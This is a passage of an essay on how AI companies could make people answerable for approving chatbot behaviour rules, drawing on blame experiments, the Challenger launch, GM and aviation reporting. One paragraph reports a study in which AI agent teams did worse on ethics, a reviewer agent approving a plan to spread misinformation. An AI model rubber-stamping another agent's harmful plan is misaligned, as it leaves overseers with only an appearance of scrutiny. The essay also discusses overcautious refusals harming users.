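The result complicates the case for having companies appoint a named decision-maker. A chief executive could name a junior manager, signal which rules she wants, and expect outsiders to direct most of their anger at the manager. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that openly offered interim executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership could start "untainted".

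People who make a decision can also be blamed more than those who carry it out. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) gives the example of an oil spill. A US judge allocated 67% of the blame to BP, which had made the final decisions about a faulty rig, and 30% to Halliburton, which had installed it. An engineer who trains a model on an approved rule might hope for less blame than the approvers, but the leather spray case shows that a court may still hold someone responsible for carrying out other people's decision.

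### Whether people punish the pivotal voter

In a vote, one person may settle the decision without anyone having delegated it to them. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) had three people vote in turn on how to divide money between themselves and recipients who had no vote. If the first two voted for an unequal split, the second vote settled the matter. If they disagreed, the third voter decided. The recipients could then punish each voter separately, and they punished pivotal voters, whose votes had settled the outcome, significantly more than the others.

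This does not match Puppe's test of causation, which treats an early vote for a harmful rule the same as the deciding vote. The recipients apparently cared about who could still have prevented the result.

Bartling and colleagues found that some voters voted strategically so that a later voter would have to decide. For instance, a second voter who wants the money can vote against taking it and hope that the third votes in favour. An investigator reading a decision record should therefore be slightly wary of a lone objection that had no downside for the objector. If she also argued against the rule or asked for more tests, her objection is more likely to be sincere.

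*An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), a thesis from Hamburg, later failed to replicate the main result. Recipients did not punish the pivotal voter significantly more. Punishment depended instead on how unkind each person's decision was. Voters who chose the default option also received less punishment, but only when the analysis left out other motives for punishing. When silence counts as approval, a reviewer who lets the deadline pass has chosen a default of this kind, so outsiders might judge her less harshly than someone who signed.

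It is therefore uncertain whether people punish the pivotal voter more. In both the original experiment and the thesis, however, recipients distinguished between group members and punished those who acted badly. This is evidence against the simple claim that groups escape blame. But the recipients could see every vote, whereas nobody outside Meta or OpenAI can see who approved which rule, so the public can blame everyone, nobody or the chief executive. Groups may escape blame mainly because they keep their votes private.

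### Having to explain a decision

If sharing a decision makes people less careful, a company could require them to justify it. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it often fails to improve judgement and sometimes makes it worse. It encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before they have formed an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose views they do not know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement.

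People who know their audience's view tend to move towards it. Meta's staff would have been in this position if they believed that Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions on chatbots. If people learn that they must explain a decision only after they have made it, they tend to look for arguments in their own defence. An inquiry held after a leak may therefore produce explanations without having made anyone more careful when they made the decision.

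Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish accountability for the process from accountability for the outcome. Under process accountability, a reviewer has to show how she reached her decision, for example by explaining which conversations she tested and whom she asked about teenagers. Under outcome accountability, she is judged on whether the chatbot later harmed anyone. Process accountability generally led people to weigh evidence more evenly, while outcome accountability made them more likely to keep putting money into a failing project, perhaps because only a late success could vindicate them.

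This is a reason to ask reviewers about their methods, though a company can easily turn such questions into a checklist. GM had plenty of formal procedures, and its committees still treated a stalling car as an inconvenience. Most of the research also concerned individuals' judgements in a laboratory, so it is weaker evidence about a committee whose members can rely on one another's explanations.

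### Transcripts at the US central bank

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied a real committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and most members did not know that the staff also kept transcripts. In autumn 1993 the members found out, and the central bank soon agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said once they knew the public would read it.

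Hansen, McMahon and Prat used software to sort the members' statements by topic. Other things also changed after 1993, so they compared newer members with experienced ones. Newer members had more of a reputation to build, so they would be expected to react more strongly to publication.

The newer members came better prepared. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, they covered more topics and referred more to data. When it discussed what to do, however, they engaged less with their colleagues and kept closer to the subjects that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, discussed. Publication made them both more diligent and more conformist. To judge which effect was larger, the researchers measured how much a member's choice of topics influenced what others talked about later. The newer members became more influential by this measure, which suggests that the gain in diligence outweighed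 the loss in open debate.

The members of this committee were professionals making important decisions, so the study is more relevant to a company's reviewers than any game with students. But it covers one committee and one policy change, and it measures what people talked about, not whether they set better interest rates. If a developer published transcripts of its review meetings, its junior staff might bring more test results but be less willing to contradict a senior colleague. At the central bank, the benefit seems to have outweighed the harm, but the tradeoff would be worse for a company where only a junior engineer knows that the safeguards fail in long conversations.

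### Declaring one member responsible

Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, use a mathematical model to explain why declaring one member of a team responsible can help. In the model, a project succeeds only if at least two people contribute, and any member can take charge and ask the others for help. The manager sees whether the project succeeded but not who did what, and she is reluctant to punish anyone who did not cause the failure.

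Suppose the manager declares the whole team responsible and the project fails. Somebody should have taken charge, but she cannot tell who, so she punishes nobody. The members foresee this, so nobody takes charge. Li and Schnedler call this reputation free-riding. It happens even though the members could coordinate perfectly and the manager has ample means to reward them.

Suppose the manager declares one member responsible and cannot punish the others. Only that member has something to lose, so he takes charge and asks for help, and the project succeeds. If it did fail, she would know whom to blame. If she could still punish anyone, her declaration would change nothing. The responsible member must also share the credit with everyone whose help was essential.

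Li and Schnedler prove this result from assumptions and do not offer it as a test of how real teams behave. The interviews with Australian bank staff are consistent with the result, but they cannot show that the model's mechanism produced it there. Two of the model's assumptions also fit a rules committee poorly. The manager sees only success or failure, whereas a company with good decision records can see who objected and who never opened the draft. The model also assumes that members can do wrong only by failing to help, but a reviewer can do active harm by concealing what she knows. At GM, for example, a rule protecting everyone except a named executive from sanctions would have protected DeGiorgio too.

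The model still implies that an executive named as responsible for a company's behaviour rules has little more reason than her colleagues to ask difficult questions if everyone expects the company to spread any blame across the committee.

### Reviewers among AI agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether teams of AI agents follow their developer's rules as well as a single agent does. They gave 12 business tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, working either alone or as several agents with different roles. The teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics, and people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin found the same difference in ethics. In one case, an agent that had built a fairly balanced news recommender approved another agent's plan to promote misinformation.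 Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can create "the appearance of oversight without its substance" and may weaken the scrutiny other agents apply to their own work. The claim about weaker scrutiny is their interpretation of the transcripts, but they also report experiments in which simple forms of review did not eliminate the gap in ethics. That gap nearly disappeared in two of three settings with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, and they found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models, so the gap is not a general feature of working in groups.

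### From students to professional reviewers

The experiments with mice, donations and points deliberately leave out most of what happens on a real committee. Every participant knew what harm the bad option would do, because the instructions explained it and the experimenters checked that people had understood. A reviewer with 200 pages of chatbot rules may miss the harmful passage. The experiments show how sharing a decision affects people's willingness to do something they know is wrong, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes people read less carefully, which may have been the larger problem at Meta.

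The deciders in these games also could not persuade one another. A reviewer who distrusts a rule can argue against it, as the German court expected of the leather spray directors. Discussion might reduce the effect that Falk and colleagues found, since one person's objection can make others more willing to refuse. But it might increase the effect if a senior executive who likes the draft speaks first.

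The stakes in the mouse experiment differ from those at work in kind as well as size. A student in Bonn gained €10 and left with a sealed envelope, so even the staff who handed it over did not know what she had chosen. A professional may have a career, a professional code and colleagues she will see again, which could make her more careful but also more reluctant to delay a launch. The effect of larger stakes is therefore unclear, and there is no good reason to expect the experiment's 13-point difference to reappear in an office.

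The general tendencies are more likely than the exact numbers to carry over to committees that approve AI behaviour rules. People in several games behaved worse when they shared a decision, and delegators avoided blame even when recipients had repeated chances to learn. The central bank evidence suggests that professionals also change their behaviour when they know others will read what they said. There is much less evidence that naming one person leads a committee to approve better rules.

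A developer could test fairly easily whether reviewers miss more harmful rules when they approve a draft as a group. It could plant a few harmful passages in a draft that will never take effect, ask some reviewers to approve it as a group and make others individually responsible for particular chapters, and count how many of the passages reviewers catch under each arrangement.

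## Which review arrangements leave someone answerable

An experiment with planted passages would measure how many harmful rules reviewers catch. They will miss some, and the people harmed will want to know who approved those rules and why. Six questions show how well the organisations in the earlier cases could tell them this.

| Case | Who could have stopped it? | Who knew the risk? | Who had to give reasons? | To whom? | What record existed? | What followed? |
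|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot standards | Unclear which approvers could refuse | Probably whoever drew the limits; others unclear | Meta | Senators, who got no full public answer | A list of departments | Meta removed passages; no known penalty for the standards |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Not disclosed | Staff had discussed sycophancy; some testers felt uneasy | Nobody; OpenAI volunteered an account | The public | Test results and testers' impressions | OpenAI withdrew the update and changed its launch review |
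| xAI's May 2025 prompt edit | Reviewers, if the editor had not bypassed them | Managers, after a similar edit in February | Nobody; xAI volunteered an account | The public | A company statement | New checks; any discipline undisclosed |
| Leather spray | The directors, by majority | All four directors | Directors and heads of subsidiaries | A criminal court | The decision of a special meeting | Fines and suspended prison sentences |
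| *Herald of Free Enterprise* | Crew that evening; managers beforehand | Managers who had seen the captains' requests | Crew and managers | An official inquiry | Requests for warning lights | The manslaughter trial collapsed |
| GM's ignition switch | Several committees, none clearly in charge | At least 24 employees | Employees and executives | GM's own investigator and Congress | No notes on why the first investigation closed | 15 dismissals and a $900 million settlement; no individual charged |
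| Elevidys | Peter Marks | Marks and his reviewers | Marks | The public, in writing | Signed reasons and objections | The FDA later withdrew part of the approval; no known penalty for Marks |
| TSB's computer move | TSB's board | Unclear; Carlos Abarca should have checked | Abarca and TSB | Two regulators | Abarca's assigned responsibilities | Fines for both |

Outsiders could most easily identify a responsible person in the leather spray, Elevidys and TSB cases, where it was clear before the harm occurred who made the decision or held the duty. But a good record was not enough to make someone answer for a decision. Marks published his reasons, yet nobody with power over him seems to have questioned him about them. GM's investigator, by contrast, had plenty of witnesses but no notes.

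The table covers only failures and disputed decisions, because nobody holds an inquiry when a committee catches a bad rule. It therefore cannot show which arrangement lets through the fewest harmful rules. It is better evidence of what outsiders can find out about a decision afterwards.

### Consensus and vetoes

Departments that discuss a rule until they agree can correct one another's mistakes, but an outsider can rarely tell whether the agreement was real. The minutes look the same whether a reviewer was persuaded, gave up arguing or never read the draft. Unless the company checks that the agreement is real, the company is answerable for the rule but no particular reviewer is. It could check by asking each reviewer to write down, before the meeting, why the rule is acceptable. If the lawyer writes that age checks will protect minors and the engineer writes that the checks don't work, they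 have not agreed yet.

A department with a veto is answerable for approving the rules, because it could have refused. This works only if a refusal holds, and the refusal before the last flight of the space shuttle *Challenger* did not.

Allan McDonald ran the booster rocket project at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, and represented the company at the launch site in Florida. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) what happened on the evening of 27 January 1986, the day before the launch. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. They advised NASA by telephone conference not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the coldest the seals had been on any earlier flight.

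Thiokol in effect had a veto. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said that Thiokol's advice not to launch appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's objection. That put the pressure on Thiokol, whose managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took half an hour. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch until they realised that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, according to testimony in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Thiokol then withdrew its objection.

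NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing. McDonald thought he would have to sign it, as the company's senior representative at the site, and said he wouldn't. His supervisor, Joe Kilminster, signed it in Utah and faxed it to Florida. The shuttle broke apart soon after take-off the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

Accounts differ on whether McDonald was supposed to sign the form. A KPBS obituary (2021) describes signing it as his job. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, testified that Kilminster signed all such papers and that Mulloy knew of no request for McDonald to sign. McDonald himself was unsure of the normal procedure. He denied that Kilminster had overruled him and said he had declined to sign because he thought the engineers who best understood the problem should decide. Either way, his refusal could not stop the launch, because Thiokol could have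 someone else sign.

McDonald's refusal to sign kept his name off a decision he thought wrong and left investigators with Kilminster's name on it. They still needed McDonald's help to learn what had happened. According to GPB, he was in a closed hearing when a NASA official glossed over the engineers' opposition. He raised his hand and told the commission that Thiokol had first advised in writing against the launch.

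Robert Lund, the head of engineering, explained that he changed his mind because Thiokol was used to proving to NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening its staff were trying to prove that the rocket would fail, and they couldn't. A safety reviewer with a veto over chatbot rules is in much the same position if her colleagues expect approval and ask her to prove that a rule will hurt someone. A company that grants vetoes should settle beforehand who has to prove what, and whether anyone may sign in a reviewer's place. If a superior may sign instead, the reviewer's refusal should stay attached to the approval.

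### One decision-maker, one executive or an outsider

If reviewers only advise and one person decides, a reviewer doesn't have to hold out against her own managers, but she does have to get her objection to the decision-maker in her own words. The officials who made the final decision to launch *Challenger* did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it or that its engineers still did. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, heard on the evening before the launch that some people at Thiokol were worried about the seals in the cold. The next morning, colleagues told him only that Thiokol and NASA's engineers had discussed the matter and agreed there was no problem. A decision-maker who receives only summaries like that can honestly plead ignorance. If she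 receives the objections themselves, as Marks did, she may still be wrong, but she has to explain why she rejected them.

A legally accountable executive, like a senior manager at a British bank, answers for an area of work even if she doesn't make the decisions herself, and that includes things nobody decided. This matters for behaviour rules because companies can also do harm by leaving a rule in place after complaints arrive. An executive in charge of the subject could not claim, as someone who approved a draft in March might, that her job ended with the approval. However, such a duty needs a regulator to enforce it. None of the AI laws described earlier creates this kind of post for everyday behaviour rules, so a company that sets one up voluntarily can also abolish it when it becomes awkward.

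Outside reviewers may still depend for money on the people they check. Thompson discusses the credit rating agencies, which gave their highest ratings to some very risky securities before the financial crisis. The banks selling the securities chose and paid the agencies, and an agency that gave a poor rating could expect to lose the business. The US Senate later backed a plan for an independent board to assign an agency to each new security of this kind. Banks would still have paid but could not have shopped around for a good rating. Congress dropped the plan from the final law. The companies that signed the White House accord will likewise hire their own auditors.

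Even independent experts can share the outlook of the industry they review. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, a national commission proposed adding a citizens' council to the oversight of drilling. Thompson describes an earlier federal design for such councils, which called for 10 to 20 members, including local residents and people directly affected. A council on chatbots for teenagers might include parents, school counsellors and some older teenagers. Its members would answer for their advice but not for the rule. They could press the company for its reasons, but they could not identify a decision-maker if the company had never appointed one.

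### Thompson's design responsibility

Under any of these arrangements, somebody has to notice when a subject has no reviewer or when objections stop reaching the person who decides. This is part of what Thompson means by design responsibility. He proposes that after a failure, investigators separately identify the individual acts and structural faults that contributed to it. The organisation would then appoint specific people to monitor the structure and make or recommend changes. If they neglect that job and the organisation fails again, it will be clear whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the harm.

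The two kinds of fault need different remedies. Suppose a safety reviewer approved a rule on self-harm without reading it. If she had two weeks and spent them on something else, the company should take it up with her. If she received 200 pages on Thursday and had to sign on Friday, replacing her would achieve little, because her successor would face the same deadline.

Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 for not saying which individuals were at fault. It interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report, but stated that its aim was not "to assign individual blame". One of its chairmen later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson accepts that this was an understandable political calculation, but thinks it weakened the proposals for reform. The commission blamed a general "failure of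 imagination" and wrote that information "was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so a reader could not tell which jobs to redesign.

For example, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism adviser, accused Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, of not taking the threat seriously. He also believed that the new administration had downgraded his office, giving him less direct access to the president. Either Rice neglected her duty or the office was badly placed, or both. To find out which, Thompson argues, reformers need to know who made which decisions and what alternatives they had, even if they do not want to punish anyone. OpenAI's statement that "we decided to launch the model" omits the same information.

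An inquiry can also blame too many people. Dissenting members of the commission on the financial crisis objected that it had listed so many culprits that none stood out as important.

Thompson argues that the people who monitor the structure should be independent and well informed. These requirements mirror his conditions for individual responsibility, since someone who acts under pressure or in ignorance has an excuse. They also conflict, because the people who know an organisation best have often worked there for years and made friends. He adds that the organisation needs new posts, not just another duty for existing staff. This involves even more people, though with more precisely defined tasks.

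At an AI company, a small office that approves no rules itself could oversee the review process. It might check every three months whether each sensitive subject had a reviewer and whether anyone had approved a rule without answering an objection. Its staff would need access to drafts and test results, and they should not report to the head of product. This office could need an overseer too, and that overseer another, without end. Thompson would limit this problem by giving overseers equal rank and different tasks where possible, with rules on whose view prevails if they disagree.

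### One rule approved in two ways

Suppose a company plans to offer companion chatbots to users aged 13 to 17. A draft rule allows a chatbot to tell a teenager that it missed them, which the product team thinks will make it warmer. Five months after the launch, parents complain that their children stay up until three in the morning because they feel guilty about leaving the chatbot alone.

In a consensus process, five departments receive the draft and meet a week later. The safety specialist says she is worried about lonely teenagers. Somebody from the product team says a nightly time limit is coming, and the conversation moves on. The minutes read "Companion rules discussed and agreed". The time limit is then postponed to the following year, and nobody tells the safety specialist.

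In the other process, one executive decides and each reviewer has a written scope. The lawyer checks the laws on minors in every country where the product will launch. The engineer assesses whether the age checks and the time limit work, and the safety specialist looks at emotional dependence. The specialist writes that lonely teenagers are the most likely to take the line literally, and that she would accept it only with the time limit in place. The engineer writes that the limit will not be ready. The executive approves the rule anyway. Her written reasons are that the research on dependence mostly concerns adults and that teenagers know they are talking to software. She promises to review the rule on 1 June, using figures on chats after midnight.

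| What an investigator asks | After the consensus process | After the named decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the rule? | Five departments | The executive |
| Did anyone warn about dependence? | The specialist says she did; two colleagues don't remember it | Yes, in writing, before the approval |
| Why did the company go ahead? | Perhaps because people expected a time limit | The executive found the evidence weak and accepted the risk |
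| Who knew the limit would be late? | The product team, eventually | The engineer and the executive, before the approval |
| When should someone have looked again? | No date | 1 June |

An investigator with enough time and legal power could fill some of the gaps the consensus process left. She might find a message in which the specialist complained to a friend that evening. But this would depend on luck and on the company having kept the messages.

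The fuller record also protects the engineer by showing that the warning was accurate, and it may even help the executive if her reading of the research was reasonable at the time. If she did not look at the figures by 1 June, she has to explain that separate failure, which is much easier to judge than the original decision. No reviewer's scope covered children spending money on gifts for their companions, so if the parents are also angry about that, the person who drew up the scopes should explain the omission.

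The same harmful rule passed under both processes. A clear record does not ensure that an executive decides well, although the review date might have shortened the harm by about two months. The second process also takes longer, so a company could hardly use it for every rule, but it could use it for rules about minors or self-harm.

### Objections to naming individuals

A company could appoint a decision-maker mainly to take the blame. The delegation experiments support this fear, since players who delegated an unfair choice escaped most of the punishment. Publicity can make scapegoating worse. The chairman who defended the 9/11 commission's silence predicted that if the commission had criticised Rice in a single paragraph, the *New York Times* would have written about nothing else. Thompson answers that redesigning an organisation requires knowing who decided what, but not necessarily publishing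 names. He admits that outsiders can often work out who held a given job. A company could publish the decision-maker's post and reasons, and give the name to any court or regulator that asked.

The danger is greatest when the named person is too junior to refuse. If a chief executive signals that she wants a rule and appoints a junior manager to approve it, she should answer for the pressure and the appointment. The company would also remain liable, so punishing the manager alone should not settle the matter.

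A named person may also become too cautious. She risks more by permitting something harmful than by forbidding something useful, because the harm done by refusals is harder to see. If a teenager tries to tell a chatbot about violence at home and gets only a refusal and a phone number, a journalist will probably never ask who approved that rule. A company can reduce this bias by requiring written reasons for prohibitions as well as permissions, and by counting refused conversations when it reviews a rule. It can also vary the burden of proof, which caused trouble at Thiokol, according to the subject. Someone who wants to permit romantic talk with minors should have to show that it is safe, but someone who wants to forbid questions about contraception should have to show that answering them does harm. Some excess caution would probably remain, which is easier to accept in rules on romance with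 children than in rules on medical questions from adults.

Others will object that these arrangements produce paperwork without giving anyone power. The *Challenger* commission found that the readiness reviews for that flight had produced "several inches of paper" with no mention of the O-ring problem. NASA had classed the O-rings as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Mulloy had formally restricted launches because of them, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row without the top launch officials knowing.

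Appointing someone can be equally ineffective if that person lacks authority. The 9/11 commission proposed a national intelligence director who would be personally responsible for coordinating the agencies, but according to Thompson the director never received the necessary authority over budgets and staff. An outsider can test whether a company's decision-maker has real authority by asking if she has ever refused a rule that a more senior colleague wanted, and if the refusal held.

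The hardest objection to answer is that people who fear blame stop writing things down. If the safety specialist's warning could get the executive fired, the executive may make clear that she prefers to hear warnings in person. GM's employees were already nervous about putting safety concerns in writing. Aviation regulators have long dealt with this problem because they rely on pilots and mechanics to report their own mistakes.

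### How aviation separates answering from punishment

An American pilot who accidentally flies at the wrong altitude can report it to NASA, which collects these reports because it is not the aviation regulator. NASA stamps the part of the form that has the pilot's name on it, returns that part as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It removes identifying details before sharing the report.

The regulator may still learn of the mistake in another way, for instance from an air traffic controller. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it can then officially find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he sent his report within ten days, the breach was not deliberate and he had no other violation in the previous five years. The policy excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence.

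The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires certain aviation professionals, including anyone who signs an aircraft's release to service, to report a significant risk within 72 hours. The person who approved an aircraft therefore has to report problems that come to light later. If AI companies adopted a similar duty, an executive who approved the companion rule in March and learned in May that teenagers were losing sleep would have three days to report it.

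The regulation also defines a "just culture", in which people escape punishment for acts that fit their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, in the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, bars employers from penalising staff because of what a report reveals, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. *Make flying safer!* (2024), a leaflet for aviation staff from aviationreporting.eu, describes the same protection and exceptions.

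By this standard, a reviewer who honestly underestimated a danger would explain her reasoning and keep her job, but an employee who lied to investigators would have no protection. Cases in between are harder to judge. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a thesis from Lund University in Sweden, concludes that it is unrealistic to expect Europeans to agree on where acceptable behaviour ends.

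The protections seem to encourage reporting. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020) notes a marked rise in reports after the regulation took effect, though compulsory reporting explains part of it. In a later evaluation, the European Commission (2021) found that accidents had fallen from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights, but it could not separate the regulation's effect from that of other safety measures. It also found that 11 member states had failed to appoint the body meant to protect people who report.

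A rules committee would have difficulty keeping people anonymous. The Commission observed that in small organisations, colleagues can often guess from the circumstances whom a report is about. If a committee has only one safety specialist, everyone will know who wrote a warning about emotional dependence. She would need protection from reprisals more than anonymity.

Approving a rule is also a deliberate act, unlike drifting to the wrong altitude. The aviation rules are therefore a better model for a reviewer who misses a passage than for one who reads it and accepts the risk. The second reviewer should still face possible consequences, because without them, by Bovens's definition, she is only providing information. A company could require her to defend the decision and correct the rule, and could take away her authority to approve other rules if her reasoning was poor. It could reserve dismissal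 for people who hid a warning or ignored an obvious danger.

Pilots can also send their reports to a body that neither employs nor regulates them. A reviewer worried about an everyday chatbot rule would usually have to report to the company that sells the chatbot and trust its promise not to hold the report against her.
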